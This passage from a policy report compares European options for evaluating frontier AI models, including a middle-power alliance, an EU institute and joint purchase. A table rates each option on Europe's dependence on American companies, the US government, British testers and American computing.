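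Partners could divide the work, with one country specialising in biological risks and another in cyberattacks. They could also agree on the access they expect from developers, who would then lose more by refusing. But most of these countries, like the EU, lack access to unreleased American models, and forming a group does not give it to them. Britain, which has the most experience, also has strong reasons not to upset the US government.

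Several governments called for an international agreement at the ministers' meeting on 1 December, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Newsbomb reports that the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the view in some parts of the world that AI safety is their business and not Europe's. But the United States opposes international regulation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". A body without American participation could still compare public models and collect incident reports, though it would have no more insight into American laboratories than the AI Office has.

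### How the plans would change Europe's dependence

The table compares each plan with the situation in December 2026. "Lower" means Europe would depend less on the United States. In the third column, it also covers dependence on Britain.

| Plan or proposal | Consent of American companies | Permission of the US government | American and British testers | American computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
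| EU evaluation capacity | Same; developers choose whether to use it | Same | Lower | Same for closed models |
| Access blueprint | Slightly lower, if developers follow it | Same, but with a plan for withdrawal | Same | Lower only if the fallback runs in Europe |
| ENISA and JRC platform | Same; users bring their own keys | Same | Slightly lower, in cyber defence | Slightly lower; simulations can run in Europe |
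| Safety teams inside developers | Lower, with a new law and a credible market ban | Higher; the staff would work in the United States | Lower | Higher; all work on the developer's machines |
| EU institute on the British model | Same at first, perhaps lower with a good reputation | Same | Much lower over time | Lower for open-weight models |
| National institutes | Same | Same | Lower in the largest countries | Lower where a state has secure computers |
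| Stronger AI Office | Lower for models on the EU market | Same | Lower | Same for closed models |
| European frontier developer | Lower bargaining disadvantage, but same for inspection | Same for American models | Lower | Lower for cloud services, same for chips |
| Joint purchase | Lower while the contract lasts | Same | Same | Same, or higher through greater use |
| Middle-power alliance | Slightly lower | Same, apart from diplomatic pressure | Lower towards America, perhaps higher towards Britain | Slightly lower, if partners share machines |

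Funding skilled staff is the most reliable way to change the third column, and several of the cheaper plans would provide such staff. Hungary's proposal has the largest trade-off because it would give Europe its earliest view of new models but put Europe's evaluators under American jurisdiction.

A new EU institute, a German institute and a larger AI Office would compete for the same few hundred specialists, and a developer that agreed to host one European team might refuse access to a second. The member states have not yet chosen between these plans. The Brussels Times reports that EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. The Commission would have to publish its call within a few weeks after that meeting for the evaluation capacity to have a contractor in 2027.
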